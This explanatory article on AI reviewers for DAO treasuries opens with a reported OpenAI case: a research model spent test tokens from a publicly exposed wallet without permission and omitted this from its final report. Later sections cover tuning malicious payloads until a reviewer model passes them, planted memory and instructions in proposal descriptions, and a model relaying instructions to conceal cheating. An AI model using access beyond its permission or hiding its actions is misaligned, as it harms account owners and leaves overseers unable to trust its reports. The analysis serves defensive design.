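OpenAI's October 2026 report *Using a funded test cryptocurrency wallet without authorization* concerns an internal research model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family, which was still in training. On 26 June the model's task was to update a crypto trading app and run its contracts on Sepolia, a network where developers practise with test tokens. Running a contract there requires a fee, and Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* quotes OpenAI as saying it had not supplied a funded wallet or given permission to spend money the model found by itself.

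The model tried to get free test tokens and failed. It then searched 362 addresses whose recovery phrases (the words that give access to an account) were public. One had enough tokens, and the model used them to pay the fee. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that the model's recorded reasoning questioned whether this was ethical, then treated the tokens as effectively abandoned and worthless. The model's final report omitted where the tokens came from.

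The model went ahead even though the question of permission had come up in its reasoning. Nobody had tricked it, and it hadn't misread a balance. For a treasury, its decision to proceed matters more than the value of the tokens, which was little or nothing. An agent whose payment exceeds its daily cap might similarly conclude that splitting the payment is harmless because the invoice is genuine.

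A cap wouldn't have helped here, because the model spent from an account that its operator didn't control. Limits in the DAO's contracts protect the DAO's money, but they can't stop its agent from using a key it finds elsewhere, such as a signer's key left on a shared server. The operator also has to restrict which files and networks the agent can reach.

Because of this omission, anyone who read only the final report would have concluded that the task had gone normally. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that OpenAI found the problem three months later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs. The recorded reasoning revealed more than the final report in this case, although it won't always. An independent list of the transactions the agent signed would have exposed the spending without relying on either.

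Engadget writes that the agent hid what it had done. OpenAI's published wording is narrower, stating that the model "did not disclose" its choice of account or the spending. It is unclear from the wording quoted from the report whether the omission was deliberate or careless.

The case doesn't show how often this happens. When OpenAI began publishing such reports in September, it warned that they described single instances and weren't evidence of frequency, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The case also doesn't show that the model would have taken real money. The Free Press Journal repeats the claim that it would have taken real ether on Ethereum's main network, but the model spent the tokens partly because they had no value, so it might have stopped if they had been worth something. OpenAI removed the amount, the address and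 the recovery phrase from the report, and the owner is unknown, so outsiders can't check much of this.

### How well AI systems find faults in contracts

The best-known test of AI systems on smart contracts is OpenAI's EVMbench. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes its 120 known vulnerabilities, taken from 40 code repositories that had been through public audit contests on the platform Code4rena. It has three kinds of task:

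- Detect: audit the code and write a report. Another AI model judges how many of the known vulnerabilities the report found.
- Patch: repair the code so that the original tests still pass and the attacks fail.
- Exploit: attack the contracts on a private blockchain. The grader checks whether the balances changed.

*OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose* (Harvey, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 72 per cent of the time on exploit tasks. This figure doesn't measure how likely a DAO's AI reviewer is to catch a bad proposal, because the exploit tasks use contracts that are known to be vulnerable, and the balances show whether an attack worked. A proposal under review may have no flaw, and the reviewer gets no such signal if it misses one. After testing eight models in 14 configurations, the benchmark's creators concluded that the main difficulty was discovering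 the flaw, which is a reviewer's job, rather than repairing it or building the attack.

Anthropic's *AI Agents Find $4.6M in Blockchain Smart Contract Exploits* (December 2025), cited in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026), also measures how well AI agents attack smart contracts. Such results are a good reason to expect more attackers, but they don't measure how many of a DAO's own faulty payloads a reviewer would let through.

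Another gap in EVMbench's detection score is that it measures only recall, the share of real faults that the reviewer finds. A reviewer that flagged every line of code could have perfect recall and be useless. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (2026) also counts false positives (faults reported in sound code) and runs that exceed the time limit. A DAO should treat a review that times out as a failed review. Otherwise, an attacker could get past review by submitting a payload too complicated for the reviewer to finish checking.

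*On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) tests how well several general-purpose models find faults and grade their severity across 386 samples. Severity matters in a queue because signers who receive many warnings about trivial inefficiencies may stop reading them.

None of these contract benchmarks directly tests how well a system reviews DAO payloads. A payload can be harmful without containing faulty code. The Unlock proposal called ordinary ownership functions, and the harm came from the new owner's address. A reviewer looking only for programming errors would have had nothing to report. Moonwell's price contract is closer to what the benchmarks test because it left out a step in a calculation.

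Cai and colleagues studied DAO payloads directly and identified malicious proposals, but a detection rate can't be calculated from those proposals alone. That would require a complete list of the malicious proposals, including those the software missed.

### Two false alarms a day

An AI reviewer can do well on a benchmark and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm in real use. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of faulty requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. Half the requests in the test are faulty, compared with one in 5,000 in the example DAO's queue.

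| | Test | DAO's queue |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty requests | 5,000 | 2 |
| Faulty requests flagged | 4,500 | 1.8 on average |
| Sound requests flagged | 250 | About 500 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 94.7% | 0.4% |

The reviewer is still worth having. At 40 requests a day, 10,000 requests take 250 days, so people would have to check about two flagged requests a day instead of all 40. But after months of false alarms, they may dismiss the real one too.

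The 90 per cent catch rate applies to honest errors that resemble those in the test. An attacker with access to the same model can privately revise a malicious payload until the model passes it before submitting it. The catch rate for such payloads could be close to zero. A DAO can make this attack harder by keeping some of the reviewer's instructions and tests secret, but then voters have less reason to trust the reviewer's verdicts.

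### What a second AI reviewer adds

A DAO could add a second AI reviewer and send a request to people if either one flags it. Suppose each catches 90 of 100 faulty payloads. If they make unrelated errors, the second will catch nine of the ten that the first missed, leaving one. If they have nearly the same weaknesses, the second might catch only two, leaving eight. In both cases the DAO would see two approvals on each payload that got through.

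The second reviewer also adds work, because if the false alarms are unrelated, 9.75 per cent of sound requests will get at least one flag, or almost four a day. Requiring both reviewers to flag a request would cut false alarms to 0.25 per cent, but would miss 19 faulty payloads in 100 if the reviewers were independent.

How much a second opinion is worth depends on what the two systems share with each other and with the agent that wrote the proposal:

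| Shared element | Failure that could pass every check |
|---|---|
| The proposer's summary | The payload does something the summary leaves out |
| The invoice or address record | The contractor's address is false |
| Stored memory | A planted instruction changes the proposal and the review |
| The AI model | The same blind spot, or the same manipulation, affects both |
| The relay or operator | Somebody changes the request and also changes the verdict |

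Buying the second reviewer from another company is useful but easy to overrate, because it mainly addresses the problem of both reviewers using the same model. In the relay study by Fu and colleagues, four different agents all failed because the alteration happened outside them. In the memory study, false memories worked better than instructions in outside data on every model. A different model that reads the same corrupted record is likely to repeat the same false address.

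For proposal (b), the reviewer should get the payload from the Governor contract on the blockchain, through a different connection from the proposer's. Payment (a) isn't on the blockchain before it executes, so the reviewer has to fetch the transaction from Safe's queue and calculate its hash. It should include the hash in its verdict so that the signers can confirm that the reviewer examined the same transaction that is on their devices, not an earlier or altered version.

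Like a human signer, the reviewer should read the proposer's description only after it has used a conventional decoder and a simulation to list what the payload does. The proposer, or somebody who has manipulated it, could also use the description to give the reviewer instructions. In one of the cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, a model passed on unauthorised instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating, according to CNA.

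The reviewer eventually has to read the description to compare it with the payload, so the description could still manipulate it. Strangers can also write the token names and source code comments that the reviewer reads. It helps to make the reviewer answer fixed questions, such as which address receives the money, and to have ordinary software compare the answers with the calldata. A manipulated reviewer can still give a false answer, but the comparison makes the mismatch visible.

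A DAO can measure how independent its two reviewers are. It could take 100 past payloads that executed safely, change one value in each, such as the recipient, the number of decimals or the type of call, and give the altered versions to both reviewers. If each misses ten and their errors are unrelated, they should miss about one in common. If they miss eight in common, the second reviewer adds little, because it catches only two of the ten errors the first missed. The DAO should also give both reviewers the unaltered payloads to count false alarms. It has to repeat the test whenever either provider changes its model, which may happen without notice.

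The damage a deceived reviewer can do depends on its powers. If it can only hold a request until people have read it, and it wrongly calls a request safe, the signers are no worse off than they would be without a reviewer, as long as they still make their own checks. If its approval counts as one of the three signatures on payment (a), an attacker who deceives it needs to deceive only two people.
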